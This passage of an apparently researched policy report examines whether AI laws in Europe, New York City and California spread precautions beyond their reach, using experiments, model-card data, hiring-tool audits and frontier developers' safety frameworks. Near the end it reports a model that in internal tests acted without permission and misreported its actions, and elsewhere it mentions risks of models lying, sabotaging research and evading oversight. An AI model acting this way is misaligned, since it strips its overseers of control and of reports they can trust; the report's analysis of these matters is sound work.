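Andreoni's players could not avoid the compulsory gift, but Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, studied a requirement that players could ignore at little cost. They put 108 students at the University of Siena into groups of six and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token in the common fund paid 0.3 tokens to each member of the group. The instructions required a minimum gift of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session, but players could give any amount. Each player had a one-in-twelve chance of being checked. Those who were checked lost 1.2 tokens for every token they gave below the minimum, or gained 1.2 for every token above it.

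These incentives were too weak to change a selfish player's decision. Each additional token a player put in the fund returned 0.3 tokens directly and, on average, another 1.2 ÷ 12 = 0.1 through the checks, so the player lost 0.6. When the minimum was 16, a player who gave nothing could expect to lose 1.6 tokens in penalties but would be 11.2 tokens better off before penalties than if they had given the minimum. The incentive was identical in all three sessions and only the stated minimum differed, yet the minimum had a clear and significant effect on how much players gave.

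Galbiati and Vertova separated two reasons for this. They asked players how much they expected the others to give, and how much they themselves would give for each possible average gift by the others. The stated minimum changed players' expectations, and many people give more if they expect others to. But the amount players would give in response to the same average gift also differed between sessions, so the requirement had also changed their idea of a proper contribution.

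Later work supports the result. Galbiati and Vertova (2014), in *How laws affect behavior*, found that stated minimums had a sizeable effect even without penalties or rewards, and that weak incentives helped sustain cooperation. The effect may not last, though. When players repeated the game in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (2008), giving declined over time despite the requirement. Raising the minimum temporarily revived giving, while lowering it did not change the decline.

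This matters for duties that regulators seldom check. A company can learn from a published rule what others in its industry are likely to do, even if a fine is unlikely. However, companies may respond differently from students who play once for about €14, because companies have products to ship and lawyers to tell them how unlikely a fine is.

### Minimums that lower effort

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found the opposite effect in a two-player game. An agent has 120 points and decides how many to give to a principal, who receives two points for each one given. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either leave the decision free or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment.

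Most agents gave less when the principal forced a minimum. With a minimum of 10, agents left free to choose averaged about 23 points, while controlled agents averaged about 17.5. Agents who reacted badly mostly said they saw the decision to control them as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. With a minimum of 20, the averages were close because the higher minimum made up for most of the lost goodwill.

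Falk and Kosfeld's game differs from Galbiati and Vertova's mainly in who sets the minimum. In Galbiati and Vertova's game in Siena, the experimenters set it for everybody, so players could not infer from it what anyone thought of them. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, a principal chose whether to impose it on a particular agent, who could take the choice as a sign of what the principal thought of them. To test this explanation, Falk and Kosfeld ran a version in which the rules imposed the minimum. Agents gave more in that version than when the principal had chosen the same minimum.

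The agent also gets no reassurance about others' contributions from having to give at least 10 points, because nobody else gives anything. In a group game, a minimum protects generous players from those who would otherwise give nothing.

The level of the minimum matters too. Falk and Kosfeld's minimum of 10 points was less than half of what agents gave freely, so agents could give much less and still meet it. Galbiati and Vertova's highest minimum was 80% of a player's tokens, so even a player who only half complied had to give a lot. The two tokens Andreoni required were also below what most players gave anyway. Players cut their voluntary giving by most of that amount, but total giving did not fall.

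A statute resembles the minimum in the group games because an outside authority applies it to a whole class of firms. An AI law is therefore unlikely to reduce voluntary work by signalling distrust, although a developer that feels singled out by a threshold might react like one of Falk and Kosfeld's agents. The risk seems greater when one party imposes the requirement on another it deals with directly. A European customer that sends its supplier an audit clause is in the principal's position, and so is a head office that gives a careful engineering team a compulsory checklist. Such clauses and checklists can extend precautions beyond the law's reach, but they could also weaken the goodwill behind existing precautions.

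### The experiment that would measure spillover

Each of these games gives participants only one place to contribute, but a test of spillover needs two, with a requirement in one of them. Researchers could ask participants to use an AI assistant for two tasks, such as summarising contracts and answering customers' e-mails. A random half would have to check the assistant's contract summaries against the originals. Nobody would have to check the e-mails, and the researchers would count how often people did. If the control group checked 20% of its e-mails and the group with the rule checked 30%, the spillover would be 10 percentage points. If the group with the rule checked only 10%, the requirement would have drawn effort away from the e-mails. Setting a tight time limit for some participants and none for others would show whether the result depends on people having a fixed amount of effort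 to give.

None of the experiments described here required a precaution with AI in one task and measured whether people took it in another. Experiments on labels for AI-generated content come closer, since they can measure how carefully people check unlabeled content. A cheaper option would be to adapt the manager survey by naming one AI system that a law covers and one it does not, and asking managers to divide a testing budget between them. Their answers would still be only intentions, but they would cover unregulated uses.

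## Public records of compliance in Europe and New York City

No experiment has directly tested spillover, so researchers have looked for the effects of AI laws in what developers and employers publish. Developers on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face describe their work publicly and may mention the EU AI Act. A New York City law requires some employers to publish audits of their hiring software. Researchers found few traces of either law in these records, but the missing documents could have several explanations.

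### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Models on Hugging Face often come with a card, a page where the maker can describe how the model works, what data it was trained on and where it fails. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The card is the obvious place for makers to show that they comply with these requirements.

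Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and small applications, along with over a million discussion threads and more than 70 million notes that developers wrote when they changed a file. The collection covers repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine model makers.

A search for the Act's name, abbreviation and number matched 2,000 cards. Some were false matches, because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. After the researchers removed these and text in languages other than English, 1,394 cards remained, or 0.033% of all cards searched. Only 41 discussions and 132 change notes mentioned the Act.

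Two researchers labelled every match independently and then settled their disagreements. On the cards, they chose the same label 95% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most of the cards fall into a few categories. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

where *p* is the share of cards on which the two agreed and *e* is the share on which chance alone would have made them agree. Kappa for the cards was 0.91, which implies that *e* was about 46%. For discussions it was lower, at 0.79. Rare as the mentions are, the labels are reliable.

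About 81% of the 1,394 cards contain a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some makers say that their model complies with the Act. Others pass the responsibility on, for example by stating that users in the EU must follow EU rules. These statements rarely explain how anyone complies. Assigning responsibility to users may alert them to a duty, but it does not make the model safer. The share of cards that record a precaution is therefore probably lower than even 0.033%.

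In the discussions, the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion said they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026. Retiring a model ends the need to bring it up to the new standard, but people who had already downloaded these versions could keep using them without any new precautions.

### Counting precautions instead of mentions

A model maker can publish a training-data summary on the Commission's template without naming the Act, and the search would miss it. The researchers also left out private repositories and those that require users to accept special terms before access, although some owners may have restricted access because of the Act. The search could also overcount, because one company can paste the same sentence into hundreds of cards. The researchers did not check how often this happened.

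The larger problem for measuring spillover is that the labels do not show whether the law required anything of the developer, so the 0.033% figure may combine direct effects with spillover. The figure is also a share of all 4.2 million cards, including those for abandoned student projects and birdsong recognition models. Nobody knows how many of the cards are for models whose developers have duties under the Act.

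Studies of the cards' contents from before the duties began provide a better starting point, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite several. Liang and others examined 32,111 model cards and found that fewer than half of models had one, and that makers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. Yang and others found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Stalnaker and others found that 37.8% of models declared a licence that software could read.

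In the 2026 collection, 66% of models had a card, up from less than half. The increase may not be due to the Act, because the newer figure counts every card file, even one with no meaningful content, and documentation may have been improving anyway.

If a precaution is rare after a law passes, the law cannot have increased it by much. In a 2026 study of 11,682 popular dataset cards, Kapitsaki found that 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations and 3.47% described where the data came from. The Act's rules on data quality cover only high-risk systems and do not apply until December 2027, so a bias and limitations section is voluntary for now. Even if the Act had caused every such section, its positive spillover to popular datasets would be below 7 percentage points.

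The Act's exemption for open-source models would allow a more direct test. Makers of free, open-source general-purpose models must publish the copyright policy and the training-data summary, but not the other documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. To qualify, they must also publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. Researchers could score only the items that neither the duties nor the exemption requires, such as test results, known limitations and energy use. Any increase in the disclosure of those items caused by the law would be spillover.

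Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each repository, so researchers could compare the same makers' model cards at different dates. Suppose 20% of the cards describe limitations in August 2024, 24% in August 2025 and 33% in August 2026. If growth had continued at 4 points a year, the last figure would have been 28%, so the estimated spillover is 5 points. But if growth would have risen to 9 points a year even without the Act, there was no spillover. A comparison group would help rule this out, but anyone in the EU can download a public model, so hardly any maker on the site is clearly beyond the Act's influence.

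The researchers would also have to check which publishers are really exempt, to avoid counting direct effects as spillover. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many publishers rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. A model on Hugging Face does not qualify without a licence that lets people use and modify it freely.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates that they use the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

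The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the result.

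In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The sample consisted mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff, for example.

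Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in the city at the time, and 14 of these (5%) had posted an audit. Of the other 124, four (3%) had posted one. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. It also does not measure the law's direct effect, because an employer with no New York vacancy that week may have had one a month earlier.

A wider search by Gerchick and colleagues, from July 2023 to November 2024, found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Yet, by an industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies manage job applications with software, which often relies on automation or AI.

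### What a missing audit can mean

The gap between 2% and 98% does not necessarily mean mass disobedience, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same software on the same kind of applicant, and only one may need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. Jacob Metcalf, who worked on the Cornell study, called their discretion "almost unlimited", as NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports. An earlier draft of the city's rule would have covered most such tools.

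Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not check this. They call the situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document breaks the law, and list seven explanations.

| Possible explanation for a missing document | Does the law require an audit? | Did the employer audit the tool? |
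|---|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No | No |
| It has not heard of the law | Perhaps | Probably not |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong | Probably not |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes | Not yet |
| It is keeping the result private | Yes | Yes |
| It notifies candidates by e-mail or post | Yes | Yes |
| It posted the documents in an obscure place | Yes | Yes |

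The first three cases may involve no breach at all. In the last three, the employer has taken the precaution, but a researcher who counts documents could still record nothing. The 5% is therefore the rate of visible compliance, and nobody can calculate the rate of noncompliance from it.

Employers can also change their procedures so that the law no longer covers them. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a note by an employment law firm, explains that the law does not cover employers whose managers play the predominant role in the decision. If a firm gives its managers real power over the software's ranking, it has added human review, which the EU will require for high-risk systems. If the managers simply approve the ranking, applicants lose the audit and get no real human review in return. Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart, because neither posts an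 audit.

### Why employers keep poor results private

An employer that posts a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Suppose the city has a 1% chance of catching an employer that posts nothing, and would then impose the maximum daily fine for a year, $547,500. Posting nothing costs the employer $5,475 on average. If posting a bad result raises the chance of a $2 million lawsuit by half a percentage point, posting costs $10,000 on average. Posting nothing is therefore less expensive unless the chance of a fine is above about 1.8%.

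Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. Nearly all of the 386 ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8, as we would expect if employers published only good results.

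The later evidence is less one-sided. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This fits the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each, and nine ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. If low ratios were scattered at random, the share of reports with at least one would be 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about half. Many employers therefore do publish low ratios. The auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, so the published audits may not be much better than the hidden ones. Some employers hide bad results, but nobody knows how many.

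Published audits can also be poor evidence of safety. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. If all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but the share is still 28% if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones. Some auditors used invented test data in place of real applicants. One generated scores with a random number function, so the audit formally complied but provided no information about the tool.

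According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to notify people about AI tools used in employment decisions, but not to audit those tools. The law also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so it may encourage employers to test voluntarily and use the results in their defence. Because employers won't have to make any of this testing public, researchers will find it even harder to count.

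### Precautions outside the law's reach

A month after Local Law 144 took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of them posted by software vendors, although the law binds employers, not vendors. These vendor audits are the clearest candidate for spillover, because if a vendor audits a product for its New York customers, employers in Ohio that use the same product can read the result too. The benefit in Ohio may be small, however. Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers set different cut-off scores, so a tool that treats groups equally at one company may not do so at another.

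A vendor's audit can also replace an employer's own work. The 18 employer reports in the Cornell study contained 13 different audits, because some employers posted the same report as their vendor. The city lets employers pool their data, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether an audit contained any data from the employer that posted it.

One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. If that was correct, the audit was spillover rather than a direct effect of the law, but the public documents do not settle the question. Another employer told the researchers that it used automated tools for jobs elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. It limited its response to the city, much as some technology companies have kept AI products out of Europe, so applicants elsewhere gained no audit.

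Auditors have a commercial reason to extend the practice, since they can sell their services to firms that the law does not cover. But not all regulated employers have kept it up. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for tools still in use.

### Weak enforcement and small spillover

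The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Department staff had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems when they checked the same 32.

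Complaints were likely to be rare, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software ranked them. Outside monitoring has not been much better on Hugging Face. Users reported a possible breach in 15 of the 41 discussions there about the AI Act, but one user had started ten of them, and other users reported that person as spam in three.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a briefing for companies, describes 71 planned positions on top of a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. It lists Local Law 144 among the algorithm rules the department enforces. But the department's record settlement in September, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. In 2025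 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the hiring law.

A law that changes practice so little in the uses it covers has few ways to change practice in others. A firm that never audits its hiring tool has no trained testers or templates to reuse on its chatbot. If the law led 5% of employers to audit their hiring tools, and a quarter of those then audited another tool, the spillover would be 1.25 percentage points. If 1% of employers would have audited the other tool anyway, researchers would need about 1,600 employers with the law and 1,600 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about four times as large as the number of employers the Cornell students checked.

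Fear of a law can change what firms do even without required compliance work. Websites outside the reach of European data-protection law cut their third-party trackers for a few months, and American paper mills discharged less after the state fined a neighbouring mill. But firms have to believe that a penalty is possible, and New York employers have had little reason to believe this. If New York City fines an employer under Local Law 144, researchers could repeat the mill study by checking whether other employers post more audits in the following year. They could also check whether any of those audits cover tools that the law leaves out.

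They would need to allow for a second change in the city's rules. In October 2026 the department proposed requiring companies to tell customers when they are talking to an AI chatbot and to give them a way to reach a person. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December as the deadline for comments. If the city adopts the rule, customer-service chatbots will have to meet both requirements, and improvements in those precautions will no longer count as spillover from the hiring law.

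## Safety frameworks of the leading AI developers before and after the law

The largest AI developers had been publishing safety frameworks for more than two years before any American law required them, whereas most New York employers published nothing when the city began to require audits of their hiring tools. Legislators then based the law on the developers' frameworks. A framework that a company publishes in 2026 may therefore exist because of the law, or because the company already had one in 2023.

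A framework that is stricter than the law requires for the models it covers is over-compliance rather than spillover. Spillover can appear in companies and models below the legal thresholds, and in precautions against risks that the law does not name.

### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two months after it and other developers made safety pledges to the White House. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model gained a dangerous capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

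According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its post about a later rewrite, Anthropic also hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies and that these might inform laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later.

In 2025 the EU published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as one way to comply with the AI Act's safety duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. METR explains that signatories must write a safety framework, share it with the EU's AI Office and carry it out, but must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

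California's SB 53 then obliged large developers to publish a framework and follow it, although each developer still decides most of what it promises.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | None |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks in Seoul | None |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Binding, with the Code as one way to comply |
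| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its voluntary policy | None |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework for legal duties | Binding under SB 53 |

### What companies did before the duty

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. The table shows how many contained each of seven elements.

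| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Stated timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
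| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Before SB 53, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI already included capability thresholds and protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe both. The law therefore had almost no direct effect on whether these five companies' frameworks covered the two topics, although it may have changed the content.

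The first edition of METR's survey, from August 2024, is a better baseline than December 2025, because by December the EU's duties had applied for four months and California's legislature had already passed its law. METR found capability thresholds, model tests, protection of weights and conditions for halting in each policy it studied for that edition, about a year before the EU duties applied.

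Companies may still have been anticipating regulation. Anthropic hoped its policy would shape future laws, which shows that it was considering legislation from the start. But wanting to influence a law is different from hurrying to comply with one, and nothing obliged Anthropic to write its policy in 2023.

When Anthropic endorsed the California bill in 2025, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Anthropic had a reason to describe the bill as undemanding, since it wanted other companies and legislators to support it, but METR's survey shows that the description was broadly accurate for the largest developers.

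xAI is the clearest exception. The company published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after a deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes this history for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to company safety policies. The fuller version appeared in the month when the EU's duties began. The law may have prompted it, or xAI may simply have finished a late document.

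### Companies and models below the thresholds

Magic (a small American coding company), Cohere (Canada), Naver (South Korea) and G42 (United Arab Emirates) are among the twelve companies in METR's survey but are probably outside SB 53. None is known to have trained a model above the California law's threshold of 10^26 operations. All four published frameworks before the law took effect, so the law in force cannot have been the cause. The Seoul commitments are a more likely cause.

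Developers also adopted the practice loosely. Naver's framework sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Cohere's concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code rather than on catastrophes. Cohere's precautions may be more useful for a company that sells language models to businesses, but they are a different kind of safety work from what California requires.

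Twenty companies had made the Seoul promise by December 2025, and twelve of them had published a framework. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, were among the original sixteen signatories. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, still urged both to publish a full framework. It also urged Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to do so.

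More than two years after Seoul, and months after the first binding rules, the five American companies in the Index had frameworks and the four others had no full one. Most of this gap predates the law, since all five American companies had frameworks before SB 53 applied. If the law had a positive spillover to companies beyond its reach, we would expect some of the other four to have full frameworks by now, but the Index found that none did.

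Mistral is a less certain case than the Chinese companies. Its failing grade for safety frameworks, like the missing audits in New York, reflects what outsiders can see, and a developer that signs the Code can give its framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full. A European company could therefore comply with the law and still get a failing grade from outside reviewers.

OpenAI treats its smaller models differently in its two safety documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for legal compliance, covers only frontier models as the law defines them. Its older Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal computing threshold, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. This precaution goes beyond what the law regulates, but the law did not cause it because the policy came first.

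### Risks and internal uses that the law leaves out

California's rules and the European Code both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Only the European Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as a campaign that uses AI to interfere with an election. Testing the same model for manipulation is therefore regulated in Europe but not in California.

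In METR's survey, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's frameworks listed manipulation as a risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for both California and Europe. The framework does not limit this category to European users.

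The addition of manipulation to OpenAI's framework is the best candidate for spillover in the frameworks, because a European duty seems to have prompted it and the document covers the same models in America. The change is small, though. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, sets no graded thresholds for it and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Building a test that shows whether a model can manipulate voters would take much more work than adding a heading to a worldwide document, and OpenAI has not yet committed to one.

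Other precautions that go beyond the law predate it. Six of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon, covered the automation of AI research, which could make AI progress too fast for safety teams to keep up with. SB 53 does not list this automation as a separate risk.

Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 covers cyberattacks, but its current voluntary policy has no capability threshold for them. That policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dates from July and sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI, and one for automated research. METR had listed cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2, the policy in force before the law.

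If Anthropic moved cyberattacks from its voluntary policy to its legal document, its legal commitments would substitute for voluntary ones on paper. That would not necessarily mean the company does less work on the risk, which had led it to restrict the release of Mythos a few months earlier. But Anthropic's promises about cyberattacks are now mainly in the document it wrote to satisfy regulators.

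A model can do harm before its release if, for example, it sabotages the company's own research. SB 53 requires large developers to send California confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic goes further by publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models did, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

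The practice has precursors from before the law took effect. Anthropic calls a May 2025 report on its safeguards a prototype of the Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) also notes that it promised reports on sabotage risk when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The California legislature had passed SB 53 by then, so Anthropic may have made that promise in anticipation of the law, but the May report came too early for that.

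OpenAI's legal document covers internal use only "in some cases", and then for the risk that a model evades oversight. Its Preparedness Framework is broader and requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the highest capability level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind has also added internal use to its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. This may be a direct effect of SB 53, which requires assessments of internal use.

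### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the new rules by writing a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did the same in May 2026, and its announcement (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law.

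The companies have given reasons for keeping their own safety policies separate from their legal compliance documents. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the worst risks, and it does not use the statute's definition of a catastrophe. Legal definitions also differ between California and Europe, so a company that used one document for both purposes would have to rewrite its safety policy each time a legislature adopted a new definition.

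Gallagher argues that SB 53 gives developers a reason to put vague commitments in the framework they publish under the law and detailed ones elsewhere, because the law binds them to that framework. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises remain in the voluntary policy, which no regulator can enforce.

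OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological and chemical risk "High", the second-highest rating, if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It rates the risk "Critical", the highest rating, if the model lets an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI's legal document repeats these definitions almost word for word as Tier 2 and Tier 3.

The consequences are less similar. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the first level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The legal document commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but attaches no specific step to each tier. OpenAI judges from all the evidence whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could more easily prove a breach of the first rule than of the second.

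Two disputes in February 2026 show why a company's lawyers might prefer the looser wording. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "High" for cybersecurity, without all the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that critics thought the Preparedness Framework required. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations for any update with meaningful new capabilities. It then updated Deep Think, a model mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for the model Google said it ran on. The company pointed to the older model's published evaluations and later said it had run additional ones. Gallagher complains that nobody outside the companies could settle either dispute before release.

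SB 53 was already in force when both happened. Its fines may be too small to matter here. Gallagher puts Anthropic's yearly revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, about every 26 minutes. If fines were the only consequence, a developer would have little reason to write a separate legal document. Lawsuits, bad publicity and a finding that it had broken a statute probably matter more to it.

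### Weaker promises to pause

Some companies have also weakened their voluntary documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic now lists the measures it will take whatever its competitors do. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

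Anthropic's reasons point to competition, although the timing suggests a link with the law. The company argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also found that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting they had them could force a costly slowdown.

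Dropping the promise to pause weakened Anthropic's policy and brought it closer to the legal minimum, since SB 53 does not require a pause. The same revision strengthened reporting by adding public Risk Reports, a roadmap of safety goals, and outside review in certain cases, none of which the law requires in that form. Version 3.4 also commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model, as needed, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model.

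Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute also found that these four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | What improved | Weakness the reviewers named |
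|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | Commitments to third-party audits | Withdrew its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | Broad risk assessment | Leaders can override the internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Unclear who can stop a release |
| Meta | C− | More detail on how it identifies risks | No mechanism for auditing the framework |
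| xAI | D | A fuller framework | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a decision |

Meta's revision looks most like a response to the law. In METR's December 2025 list, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. According to the Index, the company has provisions on loss of control, a risk that both California and the EU name. Meta had refused to sign the Code but still had legal duties, and it seems to have filled a gap between those duties and its framework.

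The xAI case suggests that setting a measurable threshold can also backfire. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the threshold did not apply to coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Since January 2026, a company that makes such a promise in its legal framework risks a fine for breaking it. It can reduce that risk by improving its models or by making a less precise promise, and the reviewers' complaints about missing numerical thresholds suggest that vague promises are common.

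Overall grades did not clearly improve either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Index, Meta's grade rose, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and OpenAI's and xAI's fell. The grades cover much more than frameworks, including user privacy and military work, and the institute added two indicators between editions. They are weak evidence about the law's effect, but they do not support the idea that a legal duty to publish frameworks improved safety practices in general.

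### Two precautions that no statute required

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities and did not mention any law.

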